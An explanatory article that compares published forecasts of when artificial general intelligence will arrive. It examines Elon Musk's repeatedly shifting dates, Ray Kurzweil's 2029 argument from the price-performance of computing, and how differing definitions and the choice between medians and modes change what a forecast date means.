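# Techno-optimist forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive

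## What the forecasts claim and how to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, from proving theorems to settling a customer's complaint. Published predictions of when it will arrive, which forecasters call timelines, range from the end of 2026 to after 2100. People equally enthusiastic about technology have made predictions at both ends of that range.

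Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gives the earliest date. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he thought AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist and futurist, has predicted 2029 since 1999, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own AGI project, expects AGI between 2027 and 2030. The economist Robin Hanson, no less hopeful about technology, has argued that AGI is a century or more away.

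Heads of AI companies also make forecasts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years (80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*).

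Outside the companies, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a small forecasting group's date for one step on the way to AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports figures from a standing panel of experts and proven forecasters. In the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the investor Nathan Benaich, who leads a yearly review of the field, predicts that AGI will arrive in 2027.

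| Forecaster | Year of statement | Date given | What is meant to happen by then | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2026 (January) | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | AI smarter than any one human | Pace of recent progress |
| Elon Musk | 2026 (January) | 2030 or 2031 | AI smarter than all of humanity together | Pace of recent progress |
| State of AI Report | 2026 | 2027 | "AGI", undefined | Pace of recent progress |
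| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | View from inside an AI company |
| Ben Goertzel | 2020s | 2027 to 2030 | Human-level AGI | His own research projects |
| AI Futures Project (Daniel Kokotajlo) | 2026 (April) | Mid-2028 (median) | AI that a company would not trade for its human programmers | Trend in the length of tasks AI completes |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | 2028 to 2029 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | View from inside an AI company |
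| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | AGI, shown by a long Turing test | Growth of computing power |
| Forecasting Research Institute expert panel | 2026 (April to May) | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | AI that outdoes strong professionals at non-physical work, at a capped cost | Pooled judgement |
| Robin Hanson | 2010s | A century or more away | Human-level AI | Economic history and past AI progress |

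Two of the forecasters are named Hanson. Robin is an economist, and David builds humanlike robots such as Sophia and has worked with Goertzel. The AI Futures Project's forecast is already out of date. The group's timelines shortened sharply again in November, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

### Where the finish line stands

The fourth column varies almost as much as the third. An AI that proves open theorems but cannot run a household is a hard case that shows the differences. Running a household takes physical work, such as cooking or lifting a toddler out of the bath, and mental work, such as keeping a budget, booking the dentist, or remembering that the boiler needs a service before winter. An AI might manage one kind and fail at the other.

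Musk's wording, "smarter than any human", does not settle the case, because "smarter" does not specify a task. The theorem prover qualifies if intelligence means peak performance on difficult problems, but not if it means all-round competence, and the wording fits either reading. In a later post, on 31 August 2026, Musk promised superhuman AI for anything digital by the end of 2027, excluding work that involves "shaping atoms"; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the post in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). Failure at cooking would not count against that forecast, but failure at budgeting would. By late September the claim covered all fields, with a date of 2027 or 2028, as Mehta reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026), though it is unclear whether cooking counts as a field.

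"Smarter than all of humanity" is even harder to define. It could mean smarter than the sum of eight billion separate minds, or able to do more than those people achieve by working together, which is a much higher bar. In April 2024 Musk said the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years, a claim one could at least try to check by calculation. Fortune (2024) reported this as AI being smarter than every human on earth, which is a different claim. Enough copies of the theorem prover, running on enough chips, might meet the compute standard and still be unable to run a household.

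Kurzweil's criterion is passing a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He has in mind a test that lasts for hours, because a machine can easily bluff through a short one. Since the judge sees only text, our theorem prover could pass without being able to boil an egg, provided it could talk about meals and tired children as a parent would. It would also have to hide its mathematical ability, because an ordinary person can't solve open problems on request.

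The Forecasting Research Institute gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. An AI that excelled at mathematical proofs but couldn't manage other people's budgets and diaries would not qualify, because many people do such planning for a living. However, a footnote on the same page describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard of skill and drops the cost limit.

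Surveys of AI researchers use two broader terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when every occupation is fully automatable. A theorem prover that can't cook or keep house meets neither definition, because cooking is a task and housekeeping is an occupation. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, even though occupations are made up of tasks. A survey date therefore means little unless the reader knows which milestone the question concerned.

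The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. Its Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must beat top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and Mowshowitz describes it as AI that could automate all white-collar work. None of the three milestones requires physical tasks such as housework.

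Forecasters' definitions of AGI are probably related to their dates. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it. If she is right, part of the gap between the early and late rows of the table would disappear if everyone used the same definition. Some of the gap would remain, because Hassabis means human-level cognition across the board and still says two to three years.

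### What a single year can mean

Musk and Kurzweil give point dates, meaning a year with no probability attached. A point date can stand for several beliefs. At Davos, Musk said that AI "might" pass any human by the end of 2026, and then that it would be "no later than next year". The first is a possibility and the second a near-certainty, so a headline that reads "Musk predicts 2026" is based on the weaker claim.

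A full probability distribution removes the ambiguity by assigning a probability to every year. Suppose a forecaster holds the following view, with the remaining probability spread thinly over later decades and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 10% | 25% |
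| 2029 | 8% | 33% |
| 2030 | 6% | 39% |
| 2031 | 5% | 44% |
| 2032 | 4% | 48% |
| 2033 | 3% | 51% |
| Later or never | 49% | |

The forecaster's modal date, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median date, by which the forecaster gives at least a 50% chance that AGI has arrived, is 2033. These dates come from the same forecast but differ by six years because AGI could arrive decades from now but not before today, which gives the distribution a long tail on the late side only. A modal date can also be unlikely to be right, and this forecaster gives 2027 only a 15% chance.

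The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Many readers mistook the title for the year by which its authors expected this to happen. In November 2025 the authors added a note, quoted in *AI Forecasting*, explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later.

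Conditions attached to a median can mislead in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The date of 2050 applies only if that happens, as do the quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying through by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Even odds therefore come several years after 2050, probably in the later 2050s. (The sum is approximate, because the institute took the median of each answer separately.)

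### Hope about the outcome and hope about the date

A techno-optimist expects technology to make life much better, but not necessarily soon. Musk expects both. At Davos he predicted "amazing abundance" and more robots than people, though he also wanted great care taken with AI. He ended by recommending optimism for the sake of one's quality of life, even if it means being wrong, which may be sound advice for living but is a poor way to choose a forecast date.

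Robin Hanson shares the techno-optimists' hope about AGI but rejects their early dates. The AI Futures Project expects AGI early and is alarmed by the prospect. Mowshowitz is also alarmed, because he sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 and has yet to find a plan that would make it likely to go well. The experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute expect AGI late and are fairly optimistic, with 57.5% of them predicting a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public.

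Cotra thinks people who expect AGI very soon but remain calm about it also expect a long gap between AGI and a transformed world. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Some people expect centuries' worth within months, once the AI has improved itself. Others expect a slower build-up over several years, as machines take over the physical work as well, and many of those least worried about catastrophe expect hardly any acceleration. Two people who agree on 2028 can therefore disagree about nearly everything that follows, so readers can't tell from a forecaster's date alone whether that person is fearful or hopeful.

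### What makes a forecast gradable

A forecast can be scored only if someone can tell afterwards whether it came true. Benaich's team publishes predictions each year in the *State of AI Report* and later grades them (Benaich, 2026). Its rule is that every prediction should contain "a named event, a threshold, a deadline" (State of AI Report, 2026), and it never edits the wording afterwards. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, the team counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It does the grading itself and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

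The team could have claimed one of its misses as a success if the prediction had not included numerical thresholds. In 2025 it predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases completed by AI agents, and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, and one company founder reported about $1 billion a year in transactions. But the team could not establish that either threshold had been met, so it recorded a miss.

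The 2026 edition contains nine new predictions. Eight describe an event, such as a Visa or Mastercard rule that settles who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase. The ninth is only "AGI 2027," with no definition or threshold. Its deadline is also unclear, because the team published this year's grades in early October, and if it does the same in 2027, almost three months of the year will remain.

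The blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, sorted all nine by how easily public records could settle them a year later. He judged four easy to settle, two of medium difficulty, two hard and "AGI 2027" impossible. He found evidence of rapid progress elsewhere in the report, but could not find a step from fast progress to AGI. The evidence included a rise in the share of Anthropic's model research and development led by its Claude models, from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

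Lee also considers two defences Benaich might offer. The first is that the line may be more of a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement. The second is that leaving AGI undefined could be the honest course, since a strict definition pushes the date back while a loose one allows people to say that AGI is already here. The second defence seems to support the criticism, because if the choice of definition largely settles the date, a date without a definition tells the reader almost nothing. The team's own page on accuracy rightly says that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

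Other forecasters have found partial solutions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. This makes clear who will judge, although the panel's standards may drift over the decades. The Automated Coder milestone is precise but hard to observe from outside, because it depends on what a company would prefer if forced to choose. *AI 2027* went furthest, giving enough dated detail for its errors to be measured. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that reality was moving at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. At 65%, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, not accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff.

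## Elon Musk's claim of 2026 and how his date has moved

Musk seldom explains what he means by "smarter" AI, but he usually gives a date for it, and two of those dates have already passed. Since 2017 his forecast has moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, and the milestone he is predicting has also changed.

| When Musk said it | What AI would do | By when | Time left at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
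| 2017 | Outperform people at everything | 2030 to 2040 | 13 to 23 years |
| July 2020 | Be "vastly smarter than humans" | Mid-2025 | Under 5 years |
| May 2022 | Reach AGI | 2029 | About 7 years |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | About 21 months |
| April 2024 | Have more "sentient compute" than all humans | 2029 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | Possibly the end of 2026, 2027 at the latest | 11 to 23 months |
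| January 2026 | Be smarter than all of humanity | 2030 or 2031 | About 5 years |
| March 2026 | Surpass human intelligence | About 2029 | About 3 years |
| July 2026 | Exceed the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 | About 5 years |
| 31 August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 | 15 to 27 months |
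| 22 November 2026 | Be superintelligent | Already here | None |

### From 2040 to "has arrived"

Mehta reports that Musk gave the 2017 range in response to a study that expected AI to outperform people at everything by 2060. By July 2020 he had cut his estimate to less than five years. The Independent quoted him as saying that things would "get unstable or weird" at that point, though he did not expect everything to go to hell. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020) gave the date as 2025. In May 2022 he told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely be here by 2029, according to Wadhwa and Marcus's *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk's date for AI that matches people was now about four years later than his date for AI that is vastly smarter, although AI ought to match people first.

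Musk made the April 2024 forecasts in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Besides his guess about the end of 2025, he said that if AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", it would probably come "next year, within two years" (Tangermann, *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter*). That extends the deadline to April 2026, which has also passed.

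Gizmodo quotes a stricter version of the collective target from a talk on X, Musk's social network. Musk thought that in about five years AI would surpass all humans working together and using computers to increase their output. This target is clearer than "sentient compute", but if those computers run AI, every improvement in AI also raises the human output it has to surpass.

In January 2026 Musk told podcast host Peter Diamandis that AGI would arrive that year and that by 2030 AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined, Fortune reported. He was less definite at Davos, where he gave the end of 2026 only as a possible date for AGI.

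Two months later, in March 2026, Musk replied to a post on X sharing a video that claimed humanity had three years left. He said about three years sounded right for AI to surpass human intelligence. Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026) described this as consistent with his earlier estimate of 2026, but three years from March 2026 is 2029, well after the latest date he had allowed at Davos. The two estimates are consistent only if in March he meant AI surpassing all of humanity rather than any one person.

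Two outlets reported different forecasts from Musk's July interview with *The Economist*. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, quotes him as saying that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in around five years. Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026) reports him as saying that AI will handle any task better than a person within five years. An AI could do that without exceeding the combined intelligence of humanity, and might exceed it in volume of thought while still failing at some tasks.

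Musk made his 31 August promise about digital work in a reply to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) lists the fields he supposedly named, including law, accounting and customer support. The newspaper took the list from a summary circulating on X, but Musk names no fields in the post as Marcus reproduces it.

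The September statement was also a reply to someone, the AI researcher François Chollet, who had predicted in 2021 that almost every science would become a branch of computer science over the next 10 to 20 years. Musk called that timeline "conservative" and said AI would beat all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. However, Chollet was predicting how scientists would work. Biology could become a branch of computer science while biologists remained better than any machine at choosing what to study.

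During the autumn, people began to use "superintelligence" more loosely. Kommersant reports that in late September President Trump ordered federal departments to use the word in place of "artificial intelligence", and that Musk welcomed the change. On 22 November Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", and welcomed readers to the singularity (Mark, 2026, *Elon Musk*). Two days earlier, according to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years.

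By Musk's own account, his boldest January forecast came true 39 days before its deadline. He did not define superintelligence, so it is unclear whether he also thinks AI already beats humans in all fields, a milestone he said in September could take until 2028.

The singularity is no easier to define. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus points out that Musk had already been talking about it in January, in the previous year and as far back as 2017. Marcus goes through several meanings, including technological growth beyond human control and the merging of people with machines. The most exact comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. One proof, however great, covers only one of those activities. Designing machines is another, so Good's machine could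 design better machines, which could design better ones still.

### The argument from hardware

In April 2024 Musk explained how he had reached his date, which he rarely does. His words appear in full in Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk said that the computers coming online for AI were increasing at least tenfold every year, "if not every 6 to nine months", and then settled on nine months. He added "many, many software breakthroughs", called the resulting curve "insane", and guessed the end of 2025. The argument needs four steps, of which he stated only the first two:

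1. The amount of AI hardware grows tenfold every nine months.
2. Software improves too, so each chip achieves more.
3. An AI's intelligence rises with the hardware and software behind it.
4. AI in April 2024 was close enough to the cleverest human for 21 months of this growth to close the gap.

At a tenfold increase every nine months, hardware grows by a factor of 10^(*t*/9) in *t* months, or about 21-fold in a year and 215-fold in the 21 months to the end of 2025. He also mentioned tenfold growth every year, which gives a 56-fold increase over the same 21 months, and tenfold growth every six months, which gives more than 3,000-fold.

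Published estimates are far lower than any of these. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which dominate the field, was doubling every ten months. At that rate it grows 2.3-fold in a year and a little over fourfold in 21 months, about a fiftieth of what Musk's nine-month figure implies. Counting only newly installed chips would not close the gap, because when a total grows at a steady exponential rate, the yearly additions grow at the same rate. The computing used to train the leading models is growing faster, but Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of four- to fivefold a year is still well short of tenfold.

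Musk himself gave reasons to doubt the pace. In the same interview he said that a chip shortage had held the industry back the year before, according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*. He expected the next bottleneck to be voltage transformers, which bring electricity from the grid down to a level that data centres can use. In January 2026 he put the combined effect of better models, better computers and bigger budgets at "a 10x improvement per year", according to Fortune. In 2024, hardware alone was supposed to be growing twice as fast.

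Even if hardware had grown 215-fold, the conclusion would not follow. A company with more chips can train a larger model, but it can also run more copies of its existing model or serve more customers. More copies increase the total work AI can do without making any one copy more capable, so growth in hardware supports Musk's claim about humanity as a whole better than his claim about any one person.

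The fourth step is harder to defend because it requires a scale on which both the AI and the cleverest human have known positions, and nobody has such a scale. Suppose that intelligence did depend on hardware alone, and that the gap in April 2024 was a certain number of tenfold increases.

| Size of the gap | Date at Musk's rate (tenfold every nine months) | Date at Epoch AI's rate (doubling every ten months) |
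|---|---|---|
| Two tenfold increases | October 2025 | Late 2029 |
| Five tenfold increases | January 2028 | Early 2038 |

Musk's date depends on both his growth rate being right and the gap being small. Better software would bring every date in the table forward, though again by an unknown amount. In January 2026 Musk gave an estimate of the possible gain from software. He thought the industry was "off by two orders of magnitude" in intelligence per gigabyte, meaning that a model of a given file size could be a hundred times as intelligent as today's. He did not explain how he reached that figure or how to measure intelligence per gigabyte.

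Yigit Ihlamur, an AI investor interviewed by PYMNTS, said Musk was right and agreed that building these systems would get cheaper, faster and easier. But he expected AI to pass people in more areas, "not all areas", which is a weaker claim than Musk's. Flavio Villanustre, a security executive at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, rejected the forecast because he thinks real intelligence requires self-awareness, and he saw no progress towards that in fifty years. His objection largely doesn't apply to Musk's later forecasts about digital work and "all fields", which concern what AI can do and could come true even if the AI were not self-aware.

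### How far the date has slipped

Marcus compared the April 2024 forecast with the one from 31 August 2026 and concluded that all Musk had done was "quietly push back the date", from 2025 to 2027. The two forecasts were made about 29 months apart, and the deadline moved 24 months later, so the time remaining fell by five months, from about 21 to 16. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero after another 93 months, and AI would reach the target around the middle of 2034.

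That date can't show whether Musk's forecast has slipped, because the target changed between the two statements. In 2024 AI had to be smarter than any one person, while in 2026 it had to be superhuman at everything digital, with physical work excluded. If Tangen had asked in 2024 about digital work only, Musk might have said mid-2025, reasoning that AI could skip the hard physical part. His forecast would then have slipped by 30 months. Or he might have said the end of 2027, because being superhuman at everything digital includes bookkeeping, contract law and drawing comic strips, and a machine could be smarter than Einstein without being good at all of those. In that case his forecast would not have slipped.

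The Davos statement is a better match for the 2024 one because both concern AI smarter than any human. Musk made them 21 months apart. If the Davos deadline is the end of 2026, it is 12 months later than the 2024 deadline, and the time remaining fell from 21 months to 11. If that trend continued, such AI would arrive around the beginning of 2028. If the Davos deadline is the end of 2027, it is 24 months later, and the time remaining grew from 21 months to 23. On that trend, such AI would never arrive. Neither comparison is exact, because Musk said "probably" in 2024, which is stronger than the "might" he attached to 2026 and weaker than the "no later than" he attached to 2027.

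Musk has consistently predicted that AI will overtake humanity as a whole in about five years. He gave that estimate in April 2024, January 2026 and July 2026, though his definitions varied here too. "Five years" may be more his way of saying that something is certain but not imminent than a calculation.

### Marcus's bets

Marcus has tried for years to get Musk to bet on these dates. After Musk's 2022 tweet about AGI by 2029, Marcus offered a $100,000 bet, VentureBeat (2022) reported, and within days he and Wadhwa were offering $500,000. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell suggested recording the wager on Long Bets, a website for public predictions, according to Techlife. In April 2024, Marcus offered $1 million against the forecast for the end of 2025, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising it to $10 million. Marcus offered another $1 million against the August 2026 forecast. Musk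 did not respond to either million-dollar offer.

His silence is weak evidence about what he believes. Ingham notes that in June 2026 Musk became the first person worth a trillion dollars, although his fortune has since dipped below that mark. To a trillionaire, $1 million is what one dollar is to a millionaire. Winning the bet would make no noticeable difference to him, while losing would give Marcus a public victory. Marcus also thinks the forecasts help to drive up the share prices of Musk's companies. If he is right, making them is worth more to Musk than winning the bet.

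The two men would also have had to agree on terms, because "smarter than any one human" is too vague to judge easily. Marcus does have a list of ten specific challenges, such as writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, drawn up for a separate bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. In his summer article he counted at most two of the ten as within reach of current AI, and in September he put the number at about zero. Both counts came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A bet would also need someone other than Marcus to do the counting, since he is on one side of the argument.

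### What can be said for Musk

Musk has a better defence than his critics usually allow. He said in 2020 that very clever people underestimated AI because they could not imagine a computer as clever as themselves, and progress since then has supported him. Even Bill Gates, who doubts that anyone can tell whether AI will replace workers in one year or ten, admits that it is moving faster than he expected, Fortune reports. Musk has also missed fewer dates for AI than his reputation suggests. The deadlines for his forecasts of July 2020 and April 2024 have passed, but his podcast forecast of AGI "this year" runs to the end of December, the outer limit he gave at Davos to the end of 2027, and his 2022 tweet to 2029.

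Musk's forecast of the end of 2025 was wrong, but it could still prove closer than the typical researcher's. The median date for HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 2047, and the midpoint between the two dates is 2036. If HLMI arrives before then, Musk will have been closer, even though he was forecasting an easier milestone.

This defence supports the view that AI would come sooner than most experts thought, but gives weaker support for any particular year. Someone who always answers "within two years" will be right during the last two years before AI arrives, but a listener deciding whether to retrain as an electrician can't tell whether those two years have begun. The January forecast at Davos has the same weakness, because allowing for 2027 made it safer but also means that nothing that happens in 2026 can refute it.

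### Self-driving cars

Musk began giving dates for self-driving cars before he gave any for AGI, and enough time has passed to check them. In 2015 he said that a truly autonomous car was about two years away. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. He was then confident that Teslas would reach Level 5 in 2021, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). A car at Level 5, the top of the industry's scale, can drive itself anywhere a person could. He missed all four dates, and this is not a complete list.

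Tesla has since begun a small paid robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, which started in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. Its newest vehicle, the Cybercab, is Level 4, meaning it drives itself only in certain areas and conditions. Musk was right that Teslas would one day carry passengers without a driver, but he was wrong about the timing by most of a decade, and the cars still do less than he promised. He now says that cars don't need Level 5, Andhrajyothy reports. A similar retreat may explain why he limited his forecast to digital work, leaving out the physical tasks on which his companies have been slowest.

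Musk's other projects have also run late. He originally planned to fly to Mars by 2024, but by April of that year the tentative date was 2029, and Tesla's Cybertruck pickup came out more than two years behind schedule, according to Fortune. At Davos he expected to sell humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027 if things went well, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*. On the January podcast he said that Tesla robots that are great surgeons would probably outnumber human surgeons by 2030. He has since conceded that problems with the robots' safety, design and durability will slow production. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot now in use comes close to 1% of a person's productivity.

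How much this record should count against Musk's dates for AGI depends on why his self-driving cars were late. A self-driving car has to handle rare events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, and a mistake can kill someone. A program that writes contracts or searches for proofs can fail a hundred times in private, and its users can keep the one good result. If that difference caused the delay, Musk's forecasts for digital work deserve more trust than his forecasts for cars. But if the cars were late because he tends to treat a working demonstration as a nearly finished product, that habit will affect both kinds of forecast.

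Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, used self-driving cars to dispute Musk's November announcement. He wrote that he had just learned that we have superintelligence but still no Level 5 cars, although a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The comparison counts against a claim that superintelligence is already here, but not against the August forecast, which excludes physical work and runs to the end of 2027.

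## Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and the growth of computing power

Musk has changed his date repeatedly, whereas Ray Kurzweil has kept his at 2029 for 27 years. Both men reason from hardware, but Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, also estimates how much computing is needed, which Musk's argument does not. He estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs, then looks for the year in which that much computing becomes cheap. He published his forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and defended it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

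Kurzweil has changed the milestone he predicts more than the date. In his books, the milestone is a computer passing a Turing test. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he said he had also predicted AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". On a podcast, he set a higher standard, expertise across thousands of fields, which no single person has.

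### A straight line since 1939

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of the price-performance of computing, the calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The chart has a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by ten, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line stayed roughly straight as engineers moved from relays to single transistors and then to integrated circuits.

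In the radio interview he gave the two ends of the line as 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion in the latest entry. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold gain over 81 years, but his own endpoints give about 19 quadrillion:

135,000,000,000 ÷ 0.000007 ≈ 1.9 × 10^16

The discrepancy makes little difference to the growth rate. A 75-quadrillionfold gain is about 56 doublings, or one every 17 months, while a 19-quadrillionfold gain is about 54, or one every 18 months. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. He adds that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, which implies the same rate.

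He explains the trend by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each advance makes the next one easier. He applies the law far beyond computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) traces the same acceleration back through human history to the first cells and predicts that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

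The science writer Adam Becker disputes this broader version in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter on Kurzweil. People remember recent events in detail and distant ones hardly at all, so almost any list of milestones will cluster near the present. Becker notes that Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease, none of which fits the curve. Kurzweil found the same pattern in lists from fifteen other sources, but their compilers were looking back from the same point in history. This criticism doesn't affect the 2029 forecast, which depends only on the price of computing continuing to fall.

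### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain has varied much more than his estimate of the growth rate.

| Where he gave the figure | Calculations per second in one brain | When he expected computers to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with Edge | 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) | In about twenty years, for $1,000 |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | 10 million billion (10^16) | Around 2020, for $1,000 |
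| Science Friday (2024) | About a trillion (10^12) | 2029, with no price given |

In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil described a hundred trillion connections between brain cells all computing at once. His total implies 200 calculations per second for each connection. The figure in his 2005 book is half that total. Multiplying it by a world population rounded up to ten billion gives 10^26, the total for all living people that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) takes from the book. The radio figure is ten thousand times smaller than the book's.

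A thousandfold error moves the date by only about 14 years, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings and each takes about 17 months. Spending a thousand times more money brings the date forward by the same amount. The next table shows when each sum would buy one brain's worth of computing. It assumes that a dollar bought 135 billion calculations per second in 2023, the last year on Kurzweil's chart, and that this figure doubles every 17.3 months.

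| Estimate of the brain (calculations per second) | For $1 | For $1,000 | For $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (radio interview) | 2027 | 2013 | 1998 |
| 10^16 (2005 book) | 2046 | 2032 | 2018 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Edge) | 2048 | 2033 | 2019 |
| 10^19 (a thousand times the 2005 estimate) | 2061 | 2046 | 2032 |

None of the combinations gives 2029. The closest is a trillion calculations per second for a dollar, and Kurzweil may have had this in mind when he said on the radio that computing was "right on that track". But it's hard to see why AGI would arrive only once a brain's worth of computing costs a dollar, since companies would pay far more for a machine that could do a person's job.

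The 2005 book had a clearer schedule. According to the German computing magazine Computerwoche, it predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, that computers would be able to simulate an entire human brain by 2025, and that machine intelligence would match the human kind "in range and subtlety" by 2030. Kurzweil therefore expected the hardware about ten years before human-level machine intelligence.

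By Kurzweil's own chart, $1,000 bought about 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2023, roughly a seventy-fourth of the 10^16 he had expected it to buy by 2020. At the present rate, it will not buy 10^16 until about 2032. Anyone with a bigger budget, however, could buy that much computing power long ago. Kurzweil notes that a Google Cloud machine could perform about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second in 2023, enough for 2,600 brains by his 2005 estimate, yet nobody had AGI that year. The year when computers match the brain's estimated computing power therefore can't be the year AGI arrives unless the software is ready too. The same problem affects other forecasts based on computing trends, such as those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

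### Where the software was supposed to come from

Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough. In 2005 he called it "necessary but not sufficient" and considered the software of intelligence "even more critical". He expected researchers to get that software by reverse-engineering the brain. AI Impacts reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Brain scanners double their resolution every year.
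2. Databases of scans and brain models also double about once a year.
3. Researchers turn new data into working models soon after they collect it.
4. By the end of the 2020s they will therefore understand the brain well enough to build software that thinks like a person.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. Kurzweil gives a target for hardware, though the number keeps changing, but he gives none for understanding, so he can't calculate a date from any growth rate.

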